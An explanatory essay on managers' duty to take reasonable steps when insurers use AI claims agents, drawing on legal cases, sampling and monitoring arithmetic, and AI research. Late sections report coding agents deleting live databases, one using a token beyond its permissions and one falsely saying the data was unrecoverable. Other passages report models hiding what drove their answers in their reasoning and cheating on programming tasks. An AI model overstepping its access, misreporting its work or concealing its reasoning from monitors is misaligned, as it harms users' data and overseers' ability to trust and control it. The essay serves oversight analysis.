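Tempe fits this description only in part. Vasquez had control, and she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and seldom checked her work. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers as a contributing cause, yet only Vasquez faced a criminal charge.

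A Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025). In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through a junction at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

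Tesla blamed McGee, but the judge sent the case to trial because a reasonable jury could find that Autopilot was defectively designed (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). The jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and the judge refused to set the verdict aside (Insurance Journal, 2026).

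Tesla's appeal, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists as pending, could still change the result. The Chamber argues in its brief that the law should not require carmakers to add non-standard safety features. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The case is also about a product's design, so it bears more directly on the supplier of a claims agent than on the manager who uses it. Still, the jury accepted that a careless human supervisor and a poorly designed system can both be at fault.

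At the insurer, the handler who clicks "approve" is in Vasquez's position and the claims manager is closer to Uber's. If the handler approves three hundred wrong refusals, the insurer might dismiss the handler. But section 66A concerns the manager's own steps, so the FCA would ask how many decisions the handler had to review, with what information, and whether anyone checked the results. The manager could become a crumple zone too, if the board bought the agent and refused to pay for reviewers. The test gives the manager some protection here, since a manager who had asked for reviewers in writing would have a much better answer than one who had not asked.

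In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), written before AI agents were in wide use, Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what most of them require. He also concluded that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let institutions shift responsibility to front-line staff. He proposed that a government agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm.

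His argument is stronger for agents, because they are meant to work without somebody following every step. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) criticize the EU AI Act's oversight duties as ill-suited to systems designed to operate largely on their own.

### When several agents share the work

An insurer with too few reviewers might try having agents check each other. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of this idea. In one task, AI agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the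 program had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each and discharge the rest at $500 each, an average of about $1,445 per patient.

The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

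Averaged across the models, a single agent caught a share of cases 24 percentage points higher than a team did. Much of this gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often than agents working alone, and when they noticed that it would miss patients, they tried to fix it less often. The gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and attempted a fix.

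Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety. It helped more to appoint a safety lead, one programmer agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and with authority to change any part of it. Teams with a safety lead outperformed ordinary teams by 26 points in the share of cases caught, although the effect varied across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements, for a gain of 32 points.

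In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. All five models came from Anthropic, and the researchers chose tasks in which safety conflicted with another goal. Most claims involve no such conflict, but an instruction to keep costs down could easily create one.

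Suppose the insurer split its agent into four: one to read reports, one to apply the policy, one to write letters and one to make payments. If the first misread a report, the other three could still do their own jobs correctly, and none of the four would be responsible for checking whether the customer deserved the money. A safety lead might catch some of these errors, but the lead in the experiment was itself an AI agent, so appointing one would not relieve the claims manager of the duty to supervise. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test human reviewers, though psychologists have studied the same tendency in groups of bystanders since the 1960s. A manager should expect less from three handlers asked to "keep an eye on" the refusals than from one handler who is assigned the task by name and has the time to do it and the authority to halt the agent.

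### Approval as evidence of reasonable steps

Courts have not yet decided how much weight to give a person's approval of an AI agent's actions, so the answer has to be inferred from the general test. A competent manager in late 2026 should foresee that a handler with hundreds of routine requests will start approving them automatically. Singapore's framework warned of this in January, and a leading developer has since published figures on it. Blaming the handler would not be enough either. When a Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click, regulators criticised the bank for a design that made this easy.

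If a reasonable person would have expected handlers to start approving the agent's decisions without checking them, the approvals are weak evidence that the manager took reasonable steps. A handler's initials on three hundred wrong refusals might even help the FCA, because they suggest nobody was checking whether the review worked. The FCA would still have to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps, and a manager who had given experienced handlers enough time and the original documents could have a good answer despite their mistakes.

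The proportion of decisions that handlers approve would not be enough to establish whether their oversight is adequate. If the agent makes 30 correct refusals and 2.5 wrong ones a day, a perfect reviewer approves 92% of them. An approval rate of 99.5% would be a warning sign, but only someone who already knew roughly how often the agent was wrong would recognise it.

A manager can measure the review directly by planting known errors among the agent's decisions and counting how many the handlers catch, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends. Suppose the manager plants 20 wrong refusals in a month, removes them before any letters go out, and finds that the handlers caught 16. The true detection rate probably lies between about 58% and 92%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is the kind of evidence Green wanted, which approvals alone do not provide. The 2026 paper also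 suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI, so that they keep their skills.

When an action can't be undone, even a weak check may be the best available. Suppose the agent proposes paying a building contractor £50,000, one such payment in 200 is wrong, and the insurer can rarely recover the money. Each payment carries an expected loss of £250. A reviewer who catches only 40% of the errors saves an average of £100 per payment, and one who only matches Anthropic's testers saves £34. If a review takes an hour and costs £30, it is worth doing in both cases, and by Learned Hand's reasoning omitting it would be negligent. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its checker outperformed the testers.

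The saving would be smaller if an automatic check already caught most of the same errors. It also depends on the handler reviewing these payments more carefully than other requests. A handler who gets ten a week, with the contractor's invoice and an hour for each, can ring the contractor and ask about the work. If the same ten arrive among a thousand routine requests, the handler will probably approve them as quickly as the rest.

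## Would logs and monitoring records satisfy the test?

Suppose the insurer's supplier keeps all its logs instead of deleting them after thirty days. When the FCA writes, the claims manager can hand over a complete record of some 24,000 decisions, each with its date, the model version, the documents the agent read and a paragraph of reasoning. That record includes three hundred wrong refusals, so it is mainly good evidence that the insurer broke the rules.

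### Four things a record can prove

A monitoring record is any log, alert, sample or report that shows what an agent did and how people responded. For a single refused claim, it might prove any of four things:

- What the agent did: on 3 March it refused a claim for a burst pipe and wrote to the customer.
- Why it did so: the agent's written reasoning describes the damage as a gradual leak, which the policy excludes.
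- That someone looked: on 10 March a handler opened the file and read the plumber's original report.
- That someone acted: the handler reversed the refusal and told the manager, who had similar refusals checked that week.

The reasonable steps test judges the responsible person's conduct, so it depends on whether someone reviewed the agent's decisions and acted on what they found. A log of those decisions contains none of the manager's own steps, except the decision to keep a log. The log is still necessary, because nobody can review a decision that wasn't recorded, and the insurer needs it to find the customers it owes money. But software produces logs automatically, while evidence of review exists only if people do the reviewing, so a firm can easily have extensive logs and hardly any evidence that anyone reviewed them.

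The highest level of autonomy on the Mills Review's scale relies on logs of this sort. They are also the starting point for meeting two expectations that the law firm HSF Kramer draws from the Review: firms should be able to produce evidence of how their senior managers demonstrate reasonable steps, and they should have robust ways to escalate problems.

### A safety rule that the night shift ignored

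Tony Gibson was chief executive of the Port of Auckland, New Zealand's largest import port, from 2011 to 2021. Lashers there fasten and unfasten containers on ships, using metal bars and locks. The port prohibited anyone from being within three container widths, about 7.3 metres, of a working crane. In the early hours of 30 August 2020, a foreman let two lashers work closer than that. The crane lifted two containers while a third was still attached at one corner. The third broke loose and killed one of the lashers, Pala'amo Kalati, who was 31.

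The regulator, Maritime New Zealand, prosecuted both Gibson personally and the port company, which pleaded guilty. New Zealand modelled its duty for officers, including the item about verification, on the Australian one. After a seven-week trial, a judge found in November 2024 that Gibson had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that the port had a clear and effective exclusion zone around its cranes, and to verify that it was working. The judge fined him NZ$130,000 and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 in costs. Russell McVeagh's *Gibson v Maritime NZ* describes this as the first such conviction of a director or executive of a large New Zealand company.

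Gibson was careful about safety. The appeal judgment in *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* (Gault, 2026) describes a port with ten full-time safety staff, external auditors and software for recording incidents. Gibson personally ran 30 workshops a year to hear from workers. After watching lashers remove locks from containers hanging over the wharf, he started a search for a safer method. The port then introduced platforms, which one of its trainers said were among the best things it ever did for safety. Gibson's reports to the board also counted safety observations. In May 2020, staff observed lashers 13 times by day and 8 times by night.

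The rule about cranes was badly documented, and night crews often broke it. Trainee assessment forms referred to it but the training manuals did not, and workers disagreed about what it meant. Gibson did not know that the night shift was cutting corners. The courts held that he should have found out, because a driver's death in 2018 had already shown that the port struggled to monitor "work as done", meaning what people actually do rather than what procedures require. A report to the board in March 2019 gave figures for incidents and near misses, but included a warning that they were probably wrong because staff under-reported. In July 2020 a manager sent trainers to observe the night shift, but the observations soon stopped, and Gibson should have asked why.

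Gault dismissed the appeal on 31 March 2026. He thought the prosecution had understated Gibson's achievements, and he accepted that a chief executive need not know the details of lashing and could rely on experts about whether the rule was suitable. But Gibson could not tell from a document listing the port's controls whether people followed them. Even if someone had assured him that they did, he could reasonably have relied on that assurance only if it had a proper basis. Defence witnesses testified that he was doing at least as much as any comparable officer in the country. Gault answered that "reasonable" does not necessarily mean average, and that acting reasonably in most things does not excuse an unreasonable omission in one.

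The prosecution had to prove all this beyond reasonable doubt, a much heavier burden than the FCA would face against the claims manager, although it did not have to show that Gibson had been reckless or had meant to breach his duty. It only partly succeeded, because the trial judge acquitted Gibson over a change the port had made to its crews during the pandemic. He was therefore not automatically liable for the port's failings.

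The reasoning in this New Zealand safety case applies well here, although the case does not bind a British financial regulator. The insurer's equivalent of the crane rule might be a policy that handlers reread a sample of refusals every week. Having a written policy does not show that handlers follow it. The manager needs evidence that they do, especially when they are under pressure or nobody senior is around, such as during the backlog after a storm. Counting the reviews would not be enough either. Gibson could count observations of lashers but still did not learn that the night shift was ignoring the rule.

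### The Post Office and the computer that was presumed to work

The Post Office prosecutions in Britain show the danger of relying on records from the very system whose accuracy is in dispute. From 1999, the Post Office gave subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run its branches, an accounting system called Horizon that Fujitsu built and operated. If Horizon showed that a branch should have had more cash than the subpostmaster could find, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. That is more than six times the yearly rate, and somebody should have asked whether so many subpostmasters had become dishonest or the new software was at fault.

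A change in the law made it harder to question whether a computer's records were reliable. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its output. The Post Office complained that prosecutions might fail on technical grounds and, according to the Law Gazette, got the change it wanted. The Law Commission recommended repealing the section in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts then returned to a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, quotes the classic statement of this rule, which refers to "mechanical instruments".

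A subpostmaster could in theory rebut the presumption, but the evidence for doing so was inside a system that belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* points out that defendants had no means of obtaining that evidence, and that a computer's failure may not be obvious to anybody.

About 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Fujitsu had kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions en masse in May 2024.

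The presumption still applies despite the scandal. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to abolish it. The amendment would have required courts to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable before admitting it, unless nobody challenged it or nobody could reasonably do so. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that she withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister, who preferred to deal with the problem through court rules. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited a letter in which the minister described stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and said that criminal courts in those countries still functioned.

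The argument for keeping the presumption is that almost every case now involves computer evidence. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof every time (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). That is a strong objection to reviving section 69, but a weaker one to Chakrabarti's amendment, which required proof only where somebody had a reasonable challenge. The committee approved draft rules for consultation, but these were meant to promote compliance with existing conditions for hearsay and would not have abolished the presumption. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the hearsay rules.

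American rule-makers are also undecided. In May the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules postponed action on a proposed rule for machine-generated evidence (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026), although Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026) has included such a rule since March.

A court might presume that the insurer's logging software correctly recorded what the agent read and wrote, but this would not establish that the agent was right. The log may accurately show that the agent wrote "gradual leak" even if the leak was not gradual. A language model can misread a report while every part of the computer works as its makers intended, so it is hard to say what "working correctly" would mean for a model. Whether an English court would extend the presumption to a model's conclusions is untested.

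The claims manager would also have the advantage in such a dispute, as the Post Office did. The policyholder would face the problem Baroness Kidron raised in the same debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, of how people can make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. A manager who answers a complaint by printing the agent's log again adds no new evidence. The original report and photographs of the pipe would be evidence that the agent did not create.

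### How much a clean sample proves

Checking a sample of decisions produces evidence of looking, but people tend to read too much into a clean result. Suppose a bank's agent takes a million actions in a month. Staff pick 300 at random, review them carefully and find no faults. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 sound actions in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

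(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The fault rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 10,000 faulty actions, though the true number could be zero. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews that find no faults.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every fault in the sample. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to about 2%, or 20,000 actions. The sample must also be random, so the calculation does not apply if staff choose the files that are quickest to read.

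A small sample can be enough to reveal errors if it is drawn from the decisions where they are concentrated. Over four months, the water-damage agent made three hundred wrong refusals among about 24,000 decisions, a rate of 1.25%. But it refused only about 3,900 claims, so nearly 8% of its refusals were wrong. A careful handler who reread 50 randomly chosen refusals would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake. For the same chance with a random sample of all decisions, the handler would have had to read about 320. One person can read 50 files in two or three days, so it is hard to argue that the check was too expensive.

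### How many alerts a good monitor raises

Instead of sampling, the bank could have software check every action and alert a person to suspicious ones. Suppose 0.1% of the million actions are faulty. Suppose also that the software catches 90% of these, about the same proportion as Anthropic's checker caught in its test on dangerous commands, and wrongly flags 1% of the sound actions.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
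|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty actions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sound actions | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts, or about 8%, are real. The monitor is fairly accurate, but sound actions are so much more common than faulty ones that even a 1% error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Reading the alerts at five minutes each would take more than 900 hours, enough work for six full-time staff. Anyone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 92% of the time, and would soon learn that dismissing them usually has no consequences.

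If the monitor caught 99% of faults, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 9%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 47% and cut the number of alerts to about 1,900. A manager who can choose or adjust a monitor should therefore pay at least as much attention to false alarms as to detection.

The 100 missed faults trigger no alert. If staff sampled 300 of the unflagged actions, the sample would have about a 3% chance of including any of these faults. Complaints might reveal some of them, and planting known errors would at least let the manager estimate what share the monitor misses. A few misses would not prove in law that the manager had failed, since a reasonable monitor does not have to be perfect. But a manager who has seen these figures could not honestly tell the board that every unflagged action is free of faults.

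### The agent's own account of its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before answering. The claims agent's reasoning appears to be the missing evidence of why it refused a claim. Researchers have tested how closely such reasoning reflects what drove the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines cases in which a hint added to a multiple-choice question changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning gave a plausible route to the answer but left out the hint. Much more capable models have since replaced both, so the percentages are dated.

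Other results are more encouraging. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) found that when a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. They also warned developers against training models to produce reasoning that merely looks good, since that could make it less informative. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that models were much worse at following instructions about the wording of their reasoning than about the wording of their answers. This is some reason to trust the reasoning for now, though it may not hold for later models.

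An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it made a decision. If its reasoning for refusing a claim mentions only a gradual leak, something else may still have determined the outcome, such as the size of the claim or an instruction to control costs.

The same text can be valuable as a warning sign. If the reasoning for a refusal mentions keeping payouts below a target, a handler should investigate at once, even without knowing whether the target really caused the refusal. The insurer loses an hour if the mention is harmless, but it may otherwise find a fault affecting hundreds of customers. The insurer should also check whether it receives the full reasoning, because some developers give their customers only a summary.

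A better way to investigate why an agent refused a claim is to change one fact and run the claim again. If the agent refuses a £20,000 claim but pays an otherwise identical one for £2,000, the amount influenced the decision, even if the written reasoning doesn't mention it. The insurer would have to run each version several times, because the agent may not always give the same answer. It would also need to have kept the model version that refused the claim, or it would be testing a different agent.

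### Records that help the other side

A monitoring record can also be the best evidence against the person who kept it. Knight Capital's own system sent 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but they went unread. Gibson's case was harder to defend because the board had learned from the 2019 report that the port's safety figures were unreliable.

An alert that somebody opened and left unanswered proves that they knew of the problem from that moment. An unopened alert at least proves that the information had reached the firm and that a competent manager could have had it. The date matters because the UK test also covers steps to stop a breach from continuing. If an alert on 14 February shows that refusals based on plumbers' reports have doubled, the manager's inaction is harder to explain from that day on.

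Monitoring less would rarely protect managers. The FCA treats a failure to ensure adequate reporting as a failing in itself, and an employer or organisation that has to prove its own precautions would have no evidence of them. Destroying records once a dispute is expected would be far worse. Keeping records is sometimes compulsory, as it is for deployers of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, and new EU product liability rules let a court presume that a product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence.

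The main danger is collecting more warnings than staff can answer. If the bank assigned one person to the 10,890 alerts, about five in six would go unread each month, and the bank would hold a timestamped record of each one. The bank would do better to accept a slightly less sensitive monitor whose alerts staff can read, or to give the agent less to do. A regulator could criticise either choice, but the manager would have made a deliberate decision and could explain it.

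A handler can answer an alert by explaining why they disagree with it, for example, "Read the plumber's report, damage built up over months, refusal correct." Even if that judgement later proves wrong, the note shows that a person considered the evidence and reached a conclusion. A "dismiss" button records only when someone pressed it.

### What makes a record persuasive

Independence matters most, for the reasons Horizon showed. The insurer should keep its own copy of the log so it does not have to ask the supplier for evidence of the supplier's mistakes. A handler who reviews a refusal should write down a decision before seeing the agent's, because agreement between them is better evidence when neither decision influenced the other. It also helps if the handler's bonus does not depend on keeping claims costs down.

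A complete record includes more than the agent's decisions. The subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's list of known errors and a record of who had altered their accounts remotely, neither of which was in a list of transactions. For the claims agent, the insurer should likewise keep error reports, the date of each update, any changes that staff or the supplier made by hand, the instructions the agent was following and the documents it read. The insurer can check for gaps by comparing the number of refusals in the log with the number of refusal letters sent.

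Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anybody validly granted its authority. The file therefore needs the manager's signed approval of the agent's limits as well as the settings. They also believe that staff in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, and argue that directors ought to know about the resulting harm even if they don't. A complete log of the official claims agent would not cover another agent that a handler had connected without approval.

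The log should be stored where neither the agent nor the people whose work it records can edit it. The insurer can also have each entry include a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the previous entry. If somebody later changes an old entry, the hash in the next entry will no longer match, and anyone who checks can see that the log was altered. This would expose the kind of silent change that Fujitsu's staff could make to branch accounts, as long as the insurer keeps a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. Hashes don't show whether an entry was true when it was written, so a false entry of "gradual leak" could stay in the log unaltered for years.

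Software is least able to supply the record of how people responded to a warning. That record should show who received the warning, what they examined, what they decided, and whether the remedy worked. Suppose the supplier updates the model on 4 February. On 11 February a handler rereads 50 refusals and finds three burst pipes that the agent had treated as gradual leaks. The manager stops all refusals that afternoon, and the supplier restores the old version the next day. By 20 February, handlers have reread all 228 refusals since the update, paid 17 customers and apologised to them, and run the three original claims through the restored version to confirm that it pays them. The file would prove that the insurer wrongly refused 17 claims, but the FCA would find it very hard to use against the manager.

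## Which steps would be reasonable in a concrete case?

Rereading a sample of refusals takes little effort. Other precautions take far more, and some are a greater burden than the harm they prevent, so a manager has to choose among them. Addleshaw Goddard's hypothetical case is useful for working out how to choose. In it, an AI tool cuts the wait for a decision from a month to two days but fails badly 5% of the time.

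Addleshaw Goddard thought the senior manager had a strong but arguable case. The technology of the time offered no way to rule out unexpected behaviour, and the manager's firm had taken "not perfect" measures to reduce the risk. The manager deliberately launched the tool but never intended the failures, so personal culpability would probably depend on those measures, which the law firm does not describe.

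### The price of three precautions

Suppose the tool is an agent that settles 100,000 home insurance claims a year. At a failure rate of 5%, it gets 5,000 claims badly wrong. If the average failure does £400 of harm, the yearly loss is £2 million. These figures are invented, apart from the 5%, and so are those in the table.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly loss prevented | Justified under Hand's formula? |
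|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every decision | £1.5 million | £0.6 million | No |
| Experts review the riskiest 8,000 claims | £320,000 | £1.2 million | Yes |
| A stop control, with daily reports on outcomes | £100,000 | £0.4 million of the £0.8 million that remains after expert review | Yes |

Expert review and the stop control each satisfy Learned Hand's formula because each costs less than the loss it prevents. Together they cost £420,000 and prevent £1.6 million in losses, but about 1,000 failures a year remain.

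Having reviewers approve every decision costs £15 a claim and catches only 1,500 of the 5,000 failures, or 30%, because reviewers tire. That rate is invented too, but it falls between the rates for Anthropic's testers (14%) and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (39%). Approving every decision would also lengthen the two-day wait, and the table doesn't include that delay.

The figure for expert review is optimistic. Experts who catch 80% of the failures they see would prevent 3,000 only if their 8,000 claims included 3,750 of the 5,000 failures. But at £40 a claim, the review pays for itself once it prevents 800 failures. That would require one in eight of the selected claims to be wrong, compared with one in twenty of all claims, so the manager needs only a moderately good way of picking risky ones. Picking at random would not cover the review's £320,000 cost, because a random 8,000 claims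 would contain about 400 failures, and catching 320 of them would save £128,000.

A stop control is useful only if failures come in clusters. If the remaining failures arrive at a steady five or six a day, every daily report looks like the last and nobody has a reason to stop the agent. But if a faulty update causes several hundred in two weeks, a report that counts complaints and decisions the experts overturned could expose the problem within days.

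### What the calculation leaves out

Losses that average £400 per customer can be very unequal. If 4,950 customers lose £200 each and 50 lose £20,200 each, the total is still £2 million, but those 50 people bear about half of it. Some of them may be old or ill, and a winter without heating could do them harm that claims figures don't include. The insurer could send every claim from a customer it knows to be vulnerable straight to a person. Reviewing 500 such claims a year at £40 each would cost £20,000. A manager who skipped this because the average harm was low would struggle to justify the decision to the regulator.

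The estimates are also uncertain. If a test on 2,000 old claims found 100 failures, the true rate would probably lie between 4% and 6%, and no rate in that range would change an answer in the table. The average harm is much harder to estimate, and a different figure could change an answer. On its own, universal approval prevents 1,500 failures for £1.5 million, so it is worthwhile if the average failure does more than £1,000 of harm. If the insurer already has the other two precautions, universal approval would catch only about 300 more failures, so the average failure would have to do more than £5,000 of harm to justify adding it. A regulator who compared universal approval with doing nothing might therefore fault a manager who had chosen better precautions.

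Some duties do not depend on cost. Hand's formula might excuse the manager for not preventing the last 1,000 failures, but the insurer still owes those customers their money. The insurer also cannot deny them a human review of a significant automated decision because reviews are expensive. ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026) summarises a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four UK regulators that includes the FCA. The regulators agree that existing duties continue to apply to AI agents, and that a firm using agents to triage claims must be able to show that it complies with the Consumer Duty. Their paper is not a statement of policy, but it does not support treating these duties as optional when compliance is expensive.

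A memo that accepts 1,000 failures a year because preventing them is too expensive would also look bad in an investigation, since it proves the insurer foresaw the harm. The manager would do better to attach a plan, with a budget, to find and pay the affected customers.

### Three managers

Suppose three insurers use this agent, and each has broken the claims rules by refusing valid claims. Their managers prepared differently:

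- Morris relied on a letter in which the supplier described good results at other insurers.
- Shah tested the agent on old claims, limited what it could pay, had experts review the riskiest claims, and followed up alerts.
- Doyle did everything Shah did, but when the supplier replaced the agent's model in June, she did not test it again.

No court has decided a case like these, so the results in the table are predictions. The last column assumes the reversed burden of proof that Parliament enacted in 2013 and the Treasury later abandoned.

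| Manager | If the regulator must prove the failing | If the manager must prove the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Morris | Morris probably loses | Morris almost certainly loses |
| Shah | Shah probably wins | Shah probably wins if his records are good |
| Doyle | Uncertain, but she is in trouble if she knew about the update | Doyle probably loses over claims decided after June |

The FCA could prove most of its case against Morris from her own file, which contains a letter but no tests. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca for relying on a supplier's assurance, even though his bank had done far more checking than Morris did. Morris could have run 2,000 old claims through the model and had a handler mark the results without seeing inside it. This weakens her best argument, which is Addleshaw Goddard's point that detailed checks on a "black box" product may not be realistic.

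Shah is in a stronger position than the manager in the original hypothetical, because he can say which measures he took and why he rejected universal approval. About 1,000 customers a year are still harmed, but the test concerns his conduct. The FCA would have to name a step that a competent manager would have added. If Shah instead had to prove that he took reasonable steps, an alert that he dealt with by telephone and never wrote down could hurt his case. A law that required "all" reasonable steps would be even harder to satisfy, because Shah could lose for not sending vulnerable customers to a person, a step that would have cost £20,000.

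For claims decided before June, Doyle has the same answer as Shah. For later claims, her test results are stale, much like the training in *Allay v Gehlen*, because they come from a model that the insurer no longer uses. She could argue that the daily reports were her check on the new model. This argument is fair if the reports revealed the problem in three days and she stopped the agent, but weak if the wrong refusals continued for two months. If the supplier never told her about the update, the FCA would ask whether she had tried to get the supplier to promise notice of changes.

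Doyle would find it hard to argue that retesting was too expensive. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) turned reported agent failures into 108 tests, and rerunning them on another model costs between $0.54 and $47. Those figures cover model usage but not staff time. However, Doyle's experts had already marked the old claims in January, so they would have needed to read only the decisions that changed.

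The same research shows why an update needs testing even if it is probably an improvement. A newer Claude model avoided five mistakes that at least four of the earlier models had made, but it still caused harm in 12% of its runs on the tests it completed. Without running her claims through the new model, Doyle could not have known which old mistakes it would repeat or avoid, or which new ones it would make.

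### When agents deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr had not realised that the test and live versions of the app shared one database. After the deletion, the agent wrongly claimed that nobody could recover the data.

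Replit has since separated test databases from live ones, and there is good evidence that this was the right fix. Wang and colleagues recreated the incident with five current models, which wiped the live records in about half of the runs. No records were lost in 15 runs where the tests used a temporary database instead.

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev's agent deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community for data engineers. He explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he had put a new website on the same infrastructure as the courses, against the agent's advice, to save $5 to $10 a month. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev had left behind the file that recorded what already existed, so his deployment software began building everything again.

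Grigorev noticed and stopped it, then told the agent to remove the duplicates. While removing them, the agent loaded the old file, which listed the real systems. It then announced its next command, and Grigorev let it continue because the command sounded logical. The command deleted everything on the list, including the database and its automatic backups. Amazon's cloud support found a copy that Grigorev could not see, and restored it 24 hours later.

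In April an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, ran into a login problem in a test system. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. According to the founder's account in Techzine, the token was meant for a limited function but had broad permissions.

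The hosting company, Railway, already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website. But Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that an older route, meant for other software, deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the database and added the 48-hour delay to that route too.

Accounts differ on what caused an interruption at Amazon in December 2025. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says that any tool or person could have caused the same interruption. It now requires peer review for access to live systems. An employee quoted by The Decoder described two such outages as "small but entirely foreseeable", but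 Amazon denies that the second one happened. Amazon's explanation may show that the fault was not in Kiro, but it would not excuse the person responsible for the access controls.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, observe that at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived because of something the agent could not reach. Larger collections of incidents also suggest that how an agent is set up matters. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues catalogued, 62 involved no attacker, and the most common causes were acting on the wrong target and having powers that nobody had limited or checked. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 incidents and conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is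 deployed, as well as on the model.

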